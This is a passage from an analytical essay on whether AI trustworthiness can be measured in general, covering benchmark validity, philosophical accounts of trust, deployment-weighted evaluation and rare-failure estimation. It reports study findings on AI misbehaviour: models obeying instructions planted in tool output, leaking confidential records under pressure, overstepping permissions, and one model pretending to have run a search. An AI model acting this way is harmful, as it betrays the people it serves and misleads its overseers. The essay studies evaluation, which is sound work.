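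Raji and colleagues found the contents of two famous benchmarks arbitrary. The creators of GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some for reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% from China. Another team found that searching in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices. A system's ImageNet score thus depended on whose weddings it had to recognise, but readers could not tell this from the score alone.

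A score that is good enough for one task can also be too low for another. Raji and colleagues quoted Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be acceptable for classifying irises, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. They did not think a larger benchmark would help, and instead recommended testing concrete tasks in a stated context, supplemented by audits and error analysis.

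Their target was the research practice of 2021, and part of the criticism now has an answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that many imperfect benchmarks could together give a good estimate of a capability such as doing mathematics, if researchers apply the formal models psychologists use for this purpose. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between two tests. If tests are this closely related, an arbitrary selection does less harm than the museum analogy suggests.

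But this answer is incomplete. A correlation of 0.73 means that results on one test account for only about half of the variation on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). *One Capability or Many?* also cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors instead of one. Correlations across models help predict which model will do better, but the person with the mushroom needs to know whether any of them is good enough. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the objection to "general purpose" benchmarks as a current problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that evaluators are turning to general abilities as models approach the top scores on narrower tests.

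Official guidance leans towards this view. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists characteristics of trustworthy AI but tells organisations to balance them according to the context of use. Organisations establish that context in Map, one of the framework's four functions.

### A formal test that covers many users but one kind of task

*U-Trustworthy Models* shows how much a relativist can prove by keeping the task narrow. It deals with models that give each case a score, from which a user makes a yes-or-no decision by choosing a cut-off. Users differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake, and a utility function represents these preferences. Let V(f, U) be the highest expected utility that a user with utility function U can get from model f by choosing the best cut-off. For a class 𝒰 of utility functions, a model f* is 𝒰-trustworthy when

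V(f, U) ≤ V(f*, U) for every U in 𝒰 and every rival model f.

In other words, no user in the class could do better with another model. The paper proves that a model meets this standard if it ranks all cases correctly by their true risk, even if its scores are wrong.

Suppose a model gives every patient exactly half of her true risk of a disease. One doctor considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, and so wants to treat everyone whose true risk is at least 10%. Another considers the two mistakes equally bad and wants to treat only those whose risk is at least 50%. With cut-offs of 5% and 25% on the model's scores, both doctors can make the same decisions as they would if they knew the true risks. But a patient who asks the model for her own risk will get an answer that is half the true figure.

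A model is calibrated when its scores match the frequencies of actual outcomes. In a simulation with 400 data sets of 15,000 cases each, a calibrated model gave users less utility than a miscalibrated one that ranked the cases properly, although most evaluators would have preferred the calibrated model. *U-Trustworthy Models* therefore recommends choosing models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A trial on housing data supports this only weakly. The model with the best AUC reached a utility of 0.744 and the most accurate model reached 0.739, a difference about as large as the stated uncertainty.

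The result holds for every user whose preferences belong to the class, but the paper warns against extending it to other kinds of task, such as risk mitigation or drawing conclusions about a population. It also describes leaving the user out of "B is trustworthy to do X" as a simplification to be undone in later work. In Jones's terms this is a thin notion of trustworthiness, because it concerns only how well the model performs, though it may be enough for a statistical classifier.

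### A profile in place of a verdict

A relativist can still say something about a system as a whole. Jones calls people richly trustworthy when they also signal reliably where others can count on them, because trustworthiness that nobody can detect is of little use. Alfano and Huijts (2020), in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, extend her idea from one partner to everybody. An agent has global rich trustworthiness to the extent that:

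- it is willing and able to signal reliably to others the domains in which it is competent and would respond to their dependence; and
- there are some domains in which it does respond.

The definition uses "to the extent that" because nobody can be trustworthy to every possible partner. Trustworthiness comes in degrees along three dimensions: partner (who can count on the agent), field (for what), and extent (how compelling the agent finds each person's dependence). The second condition excludes an assistant that refuses everything, but a single domain is enough to satisfy it.

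For an AI system, we can use the behavioural test suggested above in place of extent. System B in the clinic scored 0.94 on every task, and its profile might look like this. The last two columns contain further invented results.

| Who counts on it | For what | Usual score | Score when another instruction competes | Share of failures it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Looking up doses | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
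| Doctor | Drafting letters | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Receptionist | Scheduling | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Patient | Confidentiality | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The usual scores are identical, but the assistant serves these people very differently. In 100 dose look-ups, it makes 6 mistakes and flags nearly all of them, leaving 0.6 unflagged on average. In 100 letters, it also makes 6 mistakes but leaves 3.6 unflagged on average, so the doctor has to read every letter. The patient is worst off, because her records are fairly safe only until a member of staff presses the assistant to disclose them, and it never reports a leak.

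The clinic couldn't obtain this profile by asking the assistant what it is good at. Alfano and Huijts suggest that agents can signal their trustworthiness by being open about their reasoning as well as their results, or by having someone whom others already trust vouch for them. A person who vouches accepts responsibility if the agent fails. Vouching gives users only some reason to trust the agent, and it works within a field, because users must trust the voucher's judgement about that kind of work. A regulator could vouch for the assistant's scheduling but not its letters, and a certificate that specified this would be more useful than a general approval.

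### New tasks and the spread of distrust

One objection is that a profile doesn't help with tasks it doesn't list. If nobody has tested the assistant on handling complaints, the profile has no row for them. D'Cruz distinguishes not trusting from distrusting. He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, since he has no evidence either way. The clinic could take the same attitude to the assistant and complaints, but when a complaint arrives, the receptionist still has to decide whether to give it to the assistant.

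Rich trustworthiness offers her more help than a list of scores would. If the assistant reliably recognises when a job is beyond it, she can give it the complaint and see whether the assistant hands it back. But this assumes that it will signal its limits as well on complaints as it did on doses, which is itself a general claim, about self-knowledge and candour instead of skill. Jones recognises this difficulty and considers whether someone who monitors and signals her own limits might count as trustworthy without reference to any domain. She says that the problem of domains alone does not refute the idea, but she thinks the case of the spy, whose conflict is between two people who count on him, does.

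So relativists can either refuse to assume that signalling carries over to new domains, in which case their profile gives no guidance on new tasks, or accept that at least one disposition is fairly general and needs evidence of its own. The second option seems better. Evaluators could act on it by giving a system tasks, some of them impossible, from many unfamiliar domains and recording whether it flags the ones it can't do.

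D'Cruz's view of distrust supports the same conclusion. He argues that distrust is harder than trust to confine to a narrow domain. Suppose an electrician offers to do your wiring and you refuse because you don't trust him to do it. You probably suspect that he doesn't know the limits of his competence, which gives you a reason to doubt him when he says he can do the plumbing. If you think he makes such offers because he doesn't care what happens to you, you will distrust him even more widely.

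D'Cruz supports this with examples and reasoning, but cites no experiment on how far distrust spreads. Whether it *should* spread depends on the cause of the failure. An assistant that says it can't find a dose has shown a weakness in looking up doses, but if it invents a dose and states it confidently, the clinic has some reason to doubt what it says about scheduling too. This reason is not conclusive, because a model's candour may vary between tasks, as its skills do. The model might overrate its knowledge only of rare drugs, and further tests could show this.

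A relativist can therefore accept some general warnings while rejecting general endorsements. If a system has confidently made things up in a few different domains, that could justify warning people not to rely on it for any task until they have checked it themselves. The same number of successes would not justify telling everyone to rely on it for whatever they like.

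## The view that trust in an agent is not a sum of trust on tasks

Relativists treat "A trusts B" as incomplete without a task or, as D'Cruz prefers, a domain. A few philosophers think trust in a person is more basic than trust on tasks. On their view, someone who trusts her sister has an attitude towards the sister herself, and that attitude explains why she lends her sister the car and confides in her. If they are right, trust on any number of tasks doesn't add up to trust in an agent. Good results on any number of tasks might not add up to a trustworthy agent either, but that needs a further argument, because trustworthiness, unlike trust, is not an attitude.

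### Why the person might come before the task

Faulkner gives five arguments for this order, beginning with what the sentences mean. "Mary trusts Joe" can't mean that she trusts him to do everything, and Faulkner thinks it also can't mean that she trusts him to do each act in some restricted range. If Mary wouldn't rely on Joe for anything, she doesn't trust him, but there is no particular thing she has to rely on him for. And while trusting him implies that there is something she trusts him to do, she can trust him to return a book without trusting him more generally. Faulkner concludes that three-place trust combines an act of relying with the attitude behind it, while two-place trust is just the attitude.

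Two of Faulkner's arguments concern distrust. I don't trust my car mechanic to deliver my mail, but I don't distrust him either, since delivering mail isn't his job. Faulkner infers that the opposite of distrust is trust in the person. If that trust disappears, distrust replaces it. For example, a girl who leaves her diary on her desk presumes that her parents won't read it, and once she stops presuming this, she distrusts them.

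Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton make a related point about grammar, which D'Cruz quotes: "We do not say that we distrust someone to do something." We just say that we distrust the person. *Trust within Limits* reports that they also think trust, like love and friendship, is fundamentally a relation between two people. Someone who asked which tasks a woman's love for her brother covers would misunderstand love.

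The grammatical point is weak by itself, because philosophers can define a phrase that nobody uses. Hawley, for example, defines distrusting someone to do something as believing that she has a commitment to do it but not relying on her to meet it. But D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to do so, yet it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them, since he stands to gain if they default.

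D'Cruz also disputes Faulkner's claim that when trust is lost, distrust replaces it. Suppose you learn that someone with a perfect record had no feasible alternative to being reliable. Her record no longer supports your trust, but you have found no reason to distrust her. The AI agent whose mail server blocks every unapproved letter has this kind of record.

Faulkner argues that a baby can trust its mother without thinking about her commitments or what she will do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* mentions a similar objection from Karen Jones, who argued in 2004 that three-place analyses leave out basal trust, a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines.

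The remaining argument is about trustworthiness, so it matters most to evaluators. Suppose a man who is determined to do something that will do no good asks a friend for her car keys, and she refuses. If being trustworthy meant doing what the other person trusts you to do, her refusal would have been untrustworthy. Faulkner thinks it was the trustworthy response, because being trustworthy means doing whatever is appropriate.

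A test item, by contrast, has fixed success criteria. If a simulated doctor tells the clinic's assistant to send a letter to the wrong patient, and the grader checks only whether the letter went out, an assistant that questions the address will fail. Better criteria would correct this item, but whoever writes them must already know the appropriate response, and Faulkner offers no rule for finding it.

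### How far the usual order survives

Harold Noonan replies that three-place trust doesn't have to include any act. I may trust a shopkeeper to deliver on time even if I never buy anything from him. For Noonan, this trust is the belief that the shopkeeper has a commitment to deliver on time and that I could rely on him to meet it because he recognises it.

He then derives the other forms from this one. A father trusts his son if he trusts him to do each of a significant range of things. The context determines the range, which might be acts that serve the family's well-being. To distrust someone is to believe that he has a commitment and doubt whether he will meet it, so nobody distrusts the mechanic to deliver the mail, because he has no commitment to deliver it. A father who refuses to give a reckless son the car keys is keeping a father's commitment not to give his children the means to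 endanger themselves. Noonan thinks a baby's trust is only reliance, like a dog's expectation that its master will feed it.

This reply defeats the claim that three-place trust is a hybrid, and with it the argument from the mechanic. It also weakens the argument from meaning, because the objection that no single range of acts is adequate does not apply to a range that varies with context. Simion and Kelp similarly let context determine which tasks are relevant.

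But Noonan's claim is that all the facts about whom we trust to do what, taken together, settle whom we trust. That leaves open which facts explain which. A complete list of the things an object would attract settles whether it is magnetic, but a magnet attracts things because of how its atoms line up. Faulkner can likewise accept Noonan's claim and still hold that Mary trusts Joe to return the book because she trusts Joe.

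Noonan's answer about the car keys also shows that his view would be of little help to an evaluator. The father's commitment covers keys, fireworks, thin ice and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Only someone who already understands what fathers owe their children could continue the list. So even if general trustworthiness is a sum, it is a sum over countless situations, most of which never arise, and an evaluator has only a sample of them.

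### Acting through trust, and trusting someone in a role

Edward Hinchman thinks that both sides have chosen the wrong basic form. He starts instead from "A does X through trust in B", as when a climber steps onto a ledge through trust in her guide. On his account, A trusts B by accepting B's invitation to do so, which amounts to an assurance that B is trustworthy in the relevant way. Her reason for trusting B lies in B's continuing responsiveness to her needs, whereas a reason for merely relying on B comes from outside the relationship, for example from B's track record. This is why B can disappoint A's trust without betraying it, as when a guide turns back in bad weather before the climber reaches the summit.

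Test scores are a track record. If Hinchman is right, they give a buyer a reason to rely on an assistant, but a buyer who chose it purely for its scores would not yet be trusting it.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, makes a similar distinction, though she discusses only trust to do particular things. Suppose you doubt that a friend will turn up for dinner but go to the restaurant anyway. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, and she thinks the friend could fairly complain that your doubt shows a lack of trust. Full trust includes the belief that he will come, and the reasons for it concern his trustworthiness in this matter, not the benefits of trusting him. A clinic short of staff may therefore have an excellent reason to try an assistant without any reason to think it trustworthy.

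In *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, Kelsall (2022) keeps the three-place form but adds a role, so that X trusts Y to do something *as* a friend, a colleague or a stranger. The role determines which motives, if any, Y needs to be trustworthy. In one of his cases, Charlie keeps John's secret only because John is rich and well connected. Charlie is reliable but not trustworthy as a friend, because friends should act out of goodwill. In another case, a devout Christian has vowed to help a beggar. She feels no goodwill towards him and acts out of religious duty, but he can still trust her as a Christian.

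Kelsall's distinction shows that the same conduct can be enough in one role but not in another. A clinic that uses an assistant as a filing clerk may care only about its conduct, but a patient who confides in the same assistant as a friend expects something that a confidentiality score doesn't measure. The distinction doesn't show that two-place trust is basic, because Kelsall accepts that trusting someone as a friend might reduce to trusting them to do certain things for certain reasons.

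### Goodwill and character

On Annette Baier's account, all trust involves relying on someone's goodwill, so relying on their selfishness or on a habit they keep up out of indifference is not trust. The account explains why trust can end in betrayal, since the person who lets us down turns out not to have cared. In a 1996 paper, Jones defined trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to our dealings with her, together with the expectation that she will be moved by the thought that we are counting on her.

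Jones's definition mentions a domain, so it isn't an account of trust in general. But goodwill could be a basis for general trust, because a person who cares about you has the same reason to return your book as to warn you about thin ice.

Jones later gave up the goodwill account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the account rules out much of our trust in strangers. If goodwill also includes conscientiousness and the like, the term becomes "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

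Nancy Potter's account comes closest to the general claim that buyers want. She distinguishes specific trustworthiness, which belongs to particular relationships, from full trustworthiness, which is a virtue. A fully trustworthy person's character leads her to take good care of what others entrust to her, with neither too much care nor too little. This would explain why some people are dependable with almost everyone. Jones objects that no one can ever be required to show a vice, yet the spy in her example has to be untrustworthy to someone. Potter could answer that the spy merely disappoints the enemy commanders, or is untrustworthy only in the specific sense.

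Motives matter even to someone who only wants good results, because knowing someone's motive helps us judge when their good conduct is likely to stop. Kelsall compares two characters from *Dracula*. In his version, the count's servant Renfield never wavers, because he fears his master and wants to be immortal. Van Helsing cares about his friends, though in extreme circumstances someone could turn him against them. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is more trustworthy as a minion than Van Helsing is as a friend, but considers the friend's trustworthiness to be of a finer kind. He adds that Dracula has to maintain Renfield's fear and the promise of immortality, whereas Van Helsing's friends need only depend on him.

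### Can AI be trusted, or only relied on?

If trust requires goodwill or moral responsibility, it may not be possible to trust AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) draws this conclusion, disagreeing with the European Commission's expert group, which had proposed that AI systems should be trustworthy, not only the people behind them. Ryan identifies five components of trust: confidence, belief in the other's competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive of the right kind. He thinks people's relationship to AI can include the first three. But an AI system has no feelings about the people who count on it, so it can't act out of goodwill, and it isn't a moral agent that we can hold responsible. People can only predict its behavior from its past performance, which Ryan calls reliance.

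One of Ryan's examples comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot driver that won't run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that calling this a betrayal would be unfair, since the robot's program allowed nothing else. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from companies. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, he wants the manufacturer held responsible.

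Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and today's general-purpose models don't fit that description well. But his reasons concern feelings and responsibility, and a model doesn't meet either requirement just by being able to do more tasks.

Critics can reply that these requirements are too human-centred, and that the demand for goodwill is too narrow even for humans. Kelsall describes a voter who trusts a politician to legalise gay marriage because she promised to. The politician has never heard of the voter and may have made the promise only to improve her reputation, but if she breaks it, the voter can complain of betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Margaret Urban Walker goes further, holding that people can be trustworthy even if they act out of fear of penalties, provided they do what they should.

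This is a good reply to Baier, but it answers only half of Ryan's argument. Walker drops the requirement of goodwill but still expects us to hold the trusted person responsible. On Hawley's account, as Kelsall explains it, inanimate objects can't make commitments and so can't betray anyone. A critic who wants trust to cover AI must also drop the requirement of responsibility, as Simion and Kelp do when they derive a system's obligations from its functions. Ryan could fairly call the result a theory of reliability.

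Evaluators may only need to ask whether a system has a single, lasting cause of good conduct on many different tasks, similar to the role that goodwill or character plays in a person. They can look for such a cause without deciding whether the system feels anything.

### Results as evidence of a common cause

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a strong enough disposition to do well on each relevant task, so each task evaluation measures part of it. On the motive and character accounts, results are at most evidence of the motive or character that makes an agent trustworthy. Ryan retells Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. However long he keeps this up, his good record doesn't make him trustworthy, and it is misleading evidence about his motive.

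Moving from task results to the general claim then means inferring a common cause. The system did well on many tasks, and a single good disposition would explain this, so the system probably has that disposition. The strength of this inference depends on what else could explain the results.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant has one general disposition to look after the people who depend on it, and a 90% chance that training instead gave it a separate habit for each familiar kind of task. She expects an assistant with the general disposition to pass 95% of the time on any task, and one with separate habits to pass 90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the results are independent of each other under either hypothesis.

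| Ten passes out of ten on | How many times likelier the passes are given the general disposition | Probability of the general disposition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | (0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar tasks | (0.95 / 0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 613 | 99% |

The scores are identical, but she learns almost nothing from the ten familiar tasks. On this view, an evaluation should include the tasks that a system without the right disposition would probably fail, even if users seldom need them. Equal scores across tasks also prove little, since six unrelated habits could have produced System B's 0.94 on every task.

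Her calculation compares only two explanations, and there may be a third, that the good conduct has a common cause other than trustworthiness. Charlie's wish to please a rich man would produce good conduct on every favour John asked of him, including unfamiliar ones. To expose him, we would have to change the circumstance his motive depends on and see whether he still keeps the secret after John has lost his money. Similarly, if the clinic suspects that the assistant protects patients' records only because its instructions say so, it can remove that instruction and test the assistant again.

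Under Simion and Kelp's rule, one clear failure refutes the general claim, whatever caused it. If trustworthiness is instead a matter of motive or character, a failure counts against it only when it reflects what guides the assistant's conduct. Disclosing a patient's record to please an insistent staff member would be a failure of this kind, but misreading a smudged dose would not.

Whether current models have a common disposition of this kind is an empirical question. If a model has none, the inference fails, and on this view the general claim is false however high the scores are. The clinic could still reasonably rely on the assistant for the tasks it had tested, because it would have a separate prediction for each one.

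## The view that general trustworthiness is average conduct over real use

A clinic that has predicted how well an assistant will behave on each task can calculate its expected average conduct once it knows how much of each kind of work the assistant will do. On the statistical view, a system is trustworthy in general if it behaves well enough on average across the mix of tasks it is deployed on. This definition doesn't depend on motives or obligations, or on whether the good conduct has one cause or many.

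### The expectation and its estimate

Qi and colleagues write the quantity as an expectation:

T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with s drawn from P

- a is the system.
- s is a situation, meaning a request together with the tools, people and conditions around it.
- m(a, s) measures how well a does in s. In the simplest case it is the probability that a acts acceptably.
- P is the deployment distribution, which gives each situation a probability equal to its share of real use.
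- E is the average of m over all situations, counting each in proportion to P.

If there are finitely many kinds of situation, T(a) is the sum of P(s) × m(a, s) over all of them. Nobody can run a system through all its future use, so the evaluator estimates T(a) from a test set Q:

T̂(a) = (1/Z) × the sum of w(s) × m(a, s) over every s in Q

Here w(s) is the weight on situation s, and Z is the sum of the weights. The right weights depend on how the evaluator chose the test set Q. If Q contains one item for each kind of situation, w(s) should be that kind's share of real use. If she drew the items at random from real use, common situations already appear more often, so every item should have the same weight. In general, w(s) should be the share of s in real use divided by its share of the test set.

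Suppose the clinic tested its two assistants equally often on all six tasks and took a plain average. System A, with its 0.80 for staying within authorised actions, would get 0.952, and System B would get 0.94. But suppose that only 2% of the work gives the assistant an occasion to exceed its authority, and that the other five tasks share the rest equally, at 19.6% each. Then:

- T(A) = 0.196 × (0.99 + 0.98 + 0.99 + 0.97 + 0.98) + 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 0.978
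- T(B) = 0.94

The plain average is nearly 0.03 too low for A. This error is a bias, equal to the sum over all tasks of (share in the test − share in use) × score. More trials of each task would make the average more precise but would not reduce the bias. B's average has no bias because B scores 0.94 on every task, so its average is the same for any mix of tasks.

A has the better average unless authorised actions make up more than about 23% of the work. In 10,000 jobs, A would make about 216 errors, including 40 unauthorised actions, while B would make 600, including 12 unauthorised actions. Under Simion and Kelp's rule, with all six tasks relevant and the threshold at 0.90, only B passes. A ranks higher on the statistical view because good performance on some tasks can offset poor performance on others. An evaluator could count an unauthorised letter as worse than a muddled appointment,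 but that would weight the tasks by their stakes rather than their frequency.

The statistical view deals well with two difficulties for Simion and Kelp. The first was where the list of relevant tasks comes from. On the statistical view, the relevant tasks are whatever people use the system for, and a random sample of use can include tasks that nobody thought to list. The second was that dividing the work more finely could turn a pass into a fail. An average doesn't change when the evaluator splits one task into two, because the two parts' shares of use add up to the original task's share.

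The drawback of that second advantage is that frequency weights give small groups of users little influence over the verdict. In the earlier example, A got every translated letter wrong, which makes it useless for the patients who need translations, but these were 2% of the letters, so the errors barely lowered its average.

### The Holographic Agent Assessment Framework

Qi and colleagues built their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework around the expectation. They make m(a, s) a list of five measurements, so that T(a) becomes a profile of five averages:

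- **Reliability:** the agent completes legitimate requests correctly, without drifting from the goal or refusing needlessly.
- **Robustness:** it keeps to its task when its inputs are hostile or faulty, for example when a retrieved document contains planted instructions.
- **Safety:** it stays within its permissions and gets confirmation before risky actions.
- **Social-ethical alignment:** it resists manipulation and discriminatory requests, and protects information about third parties.
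- **Operational integrity:** it copes with failed tools and tight budgets, and leaves a record that people can audit.

They apply these to the whole deployed system, including its prompts, tools and guardrails. Refusing a forbidden request counts as a success, and refusing a legitimate one counts as a reliability failure.

To choose test situations under the framework, an evaluator divides possible situations into regions and estimates each region's relevance (how often such situations arise) and risk (how serious a failure there would be). She then looks for a test set that covers many regions, includes the severe ones, combines several pressures in one situation and avoids near-duplicates. Qi and colleagues call this a design principle, not a fixed recipe. They also acknowledge that the weighted formula estimates T(a) only when the weights follow real use. If severe situations get extra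 weight, the formula gives a risk-aware assessment instead.

They do not reduce the profile to a single score that ignores context. One system beats another outright only if it is at least as good on all five properties and better on at least one. Otherwise, the buyer has to say how much each property matters, and the total score applies only to buyers with the same priorities.

Their first trial tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 24 invented scenarios, and it committed violations in four. In two it obeyed instructions planted in a tool's output, in another it sent confidential data outside the organisation, and in the last it forwarded staff records under emotional pressure. The researchers then added two safeguards, one marking all tool output as untrusted data and the other blocking high-risk actions until a person approved them. On the same scenarios, the violation rate fell from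 16.7% to 4.2%, or one violation, with no new needless refusals. They also rated each scenario's severity from 1 to 5. The failures accounted for 17 of the 81 available severity points before the change and 5 afterwards.

The improvement is modest evidence because the researchers had designed the safeguards in response to failures on these same scenarios. Even if the 24 scenarios had been a random sample of real use, one violation would be compatible with a true violation rate anywhere from below 1% to about 20%.

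The second trial compared 13 systems from seven model families on 100 scenarios, with 14 to 26 for each property. Nearly all the systems scored close to 1 for operational integrity, and most did for reliability, but the median for social-ethical alignment was 0.39. The median for safety was even lower. Qi and colleagues report it as 0.18, although the scores they list have a median of 0.23. The profiles also distinguished systems that a single score would not. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-oss-20B had almost the same severity-weighted failure, 0.407 and 0.418, but Llama scored 1.00 for robustness and 0.14 for safety, while GPT-oss scored 0.60 and 0.36.

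The same two safeguards reduced severity-weighted failure in all 13 systems, and eliminated it in two. Qwen3-32B hardly improved, going from 0.462 to 0.443. Most of its failures occurred when users directly asked for something forbidden, and marking tool output as untrusted doesn't address those requests.

Qi and colleagues list several limits. The scenarios ran in a synthetic sandbox, and the trials were too small to support firm conclusions about any one model. Both sets of scenarios used the same tools, so the safeguards might not work as well in other domains. An automatic rule of thumb identified the needless refusals. They want larger test sets not used for tuning, failure labels checked by people, and sampling based on deployment logs.

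The lack of deployment logs matters most for the general claim, because neither trial used frequencies from real use. The researchers deliberately made the 100 scenarios more adversarial than ordinary work to tell modern models apart. Llama's 0.14 is an average over that test set, and nobody has yet connected it to T(a), so it doesn't mean that Llama would overstep its permissions in 86% of ordinary jobs.

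### Drawing the test from real use

Several groups now take test tasks from records of what users did, mostly in programming, where detailed logs exist. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions of software engineers using an agent inside JetBrains programming tools. They compared the requests with those in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding agents. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of that test. In the sessions, bug fixes were 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, and much of the rest asked the agent to explain code, plan, review or run something.

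Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of features and fixes but only 70% of everything else. Its average success rate would be about 89% on the benchmark's mix of tasks and about 79% on the engineers' mix.

Slinko and colleagues ran the same analysis on three public collections of sessions and found a visibly different mix in each. They conclude that no distribution is realistic for everybody, and that the makers of a test should name a target use and measure it. This limits the statistical view, because T(a) has no value until someone specifies P. "This system is trustworthy" is therefore short for "this system is trustworthy over this use". Relativists could fairly say that this was their point, but the statistical view still differs from theirs because a single distribution can cover thousands of users and tasks, including ones that no list mentions.

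A test that closely follows real use is hard to build. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, began with 20,000 anonymised sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code. They sorted these into a scheme of 171 categories, chose 300 candidates that matched the overall mix, and reduced them to 129 tasks. For each task, they reconstructed the user's files and software as they were before the session. They then replayed the original agent's actions to check that they produced the same results, and the average match was about 0.92 out of 1. They intend evaluators to repeat the procedure periodically as use changes.

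But the final step also favoured tasks that distinguish between agents. Selecting tasks this way makes a test better at ranking agents but probably worse at estimating T(a), since it tends to remove routine work that every agent does well. The test also leaves out tasks whose surroundings nobody could reconstruct.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one use. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) points out that a session often doesn't start and end with a single piece of work, so it groups related interactions into episodes, each with one goal. The choice affects the measured failure rate. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in each message, it will go wrong at least once in nearly 10% of ten-message jobs.

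OpenAI has run the best test so far of whether such estimates predict a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which they could later compare with the rate in actual traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

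Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% using the difficult prompts. This supports the statistical view's main claim that a representative sample predicts ordinary conduct better than a collection of hard cases does.

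For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they found that differences in the mix of conversations mattered less. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so it represents only part of the model's use.

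Outside evaluators rarely have such logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though their estimates were still informative. For coding agents, *AgentLogs* (2026) provides 635,886 public sessions, but nearly all come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, working on popular software projects. Neither collection would represent the clinic's own work well.

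Comparing systems by their logs can also give the wrong result. If doctors give their hardest letters to System A because they think it is better, A's record will look worse than it should. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that an evaluator can make a valid comparison by combining a small experiment, which assigns systems to users at random, with a simulator that replays each system on stored requests. The large log then only makes the estimate more precise.

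### Rare, grave failures

Suppose an assistant discloses no confidential record in 300 independent trials drawn from real use. If its true disclosure rate were p, its chance of disclosing nothing in all 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n.

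| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred variations on ten basic requests would provide much less evidence than 300 separate requests, because an assistant that handles one variation of a request well will probably handle the others well too.

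At the scale of a popular model, even the bottom row may not be good enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will give one a day, on average, if it handles a million queries a day. They also show that testing each item only once can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, whose training included safety training. When the model gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% produced at least one.

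Measuring such rates directly takes a very large number of trials. *PosteriorBench* (2026) generated 50 million answers to each prompt to collect about 500 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers. This was practical only with a very small model and answers of at most 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Another approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even if it is tiny, and track how the highest of these probabilities grow as they add queries. After a suitable transformation, the growth is close to a straight line, which they fit to the ten riskiest test queries and extend to the number of queries expected in use. In their experiments on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries from a test of 900 were within a factor of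 ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry, but they are a rough basis for a certificate, and because they use only ten queries, a different test set could give a noticeably different answer.

For some narrow tasks, an evaluator can avoid sampling. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) warns that sampled problems can miss gaps in a model's ability, and proposes measuring the largest problem size up to which the model makes no mistakes. This suits multiplication, where the small cases are easy to list, but would not suit writing letters to patients.

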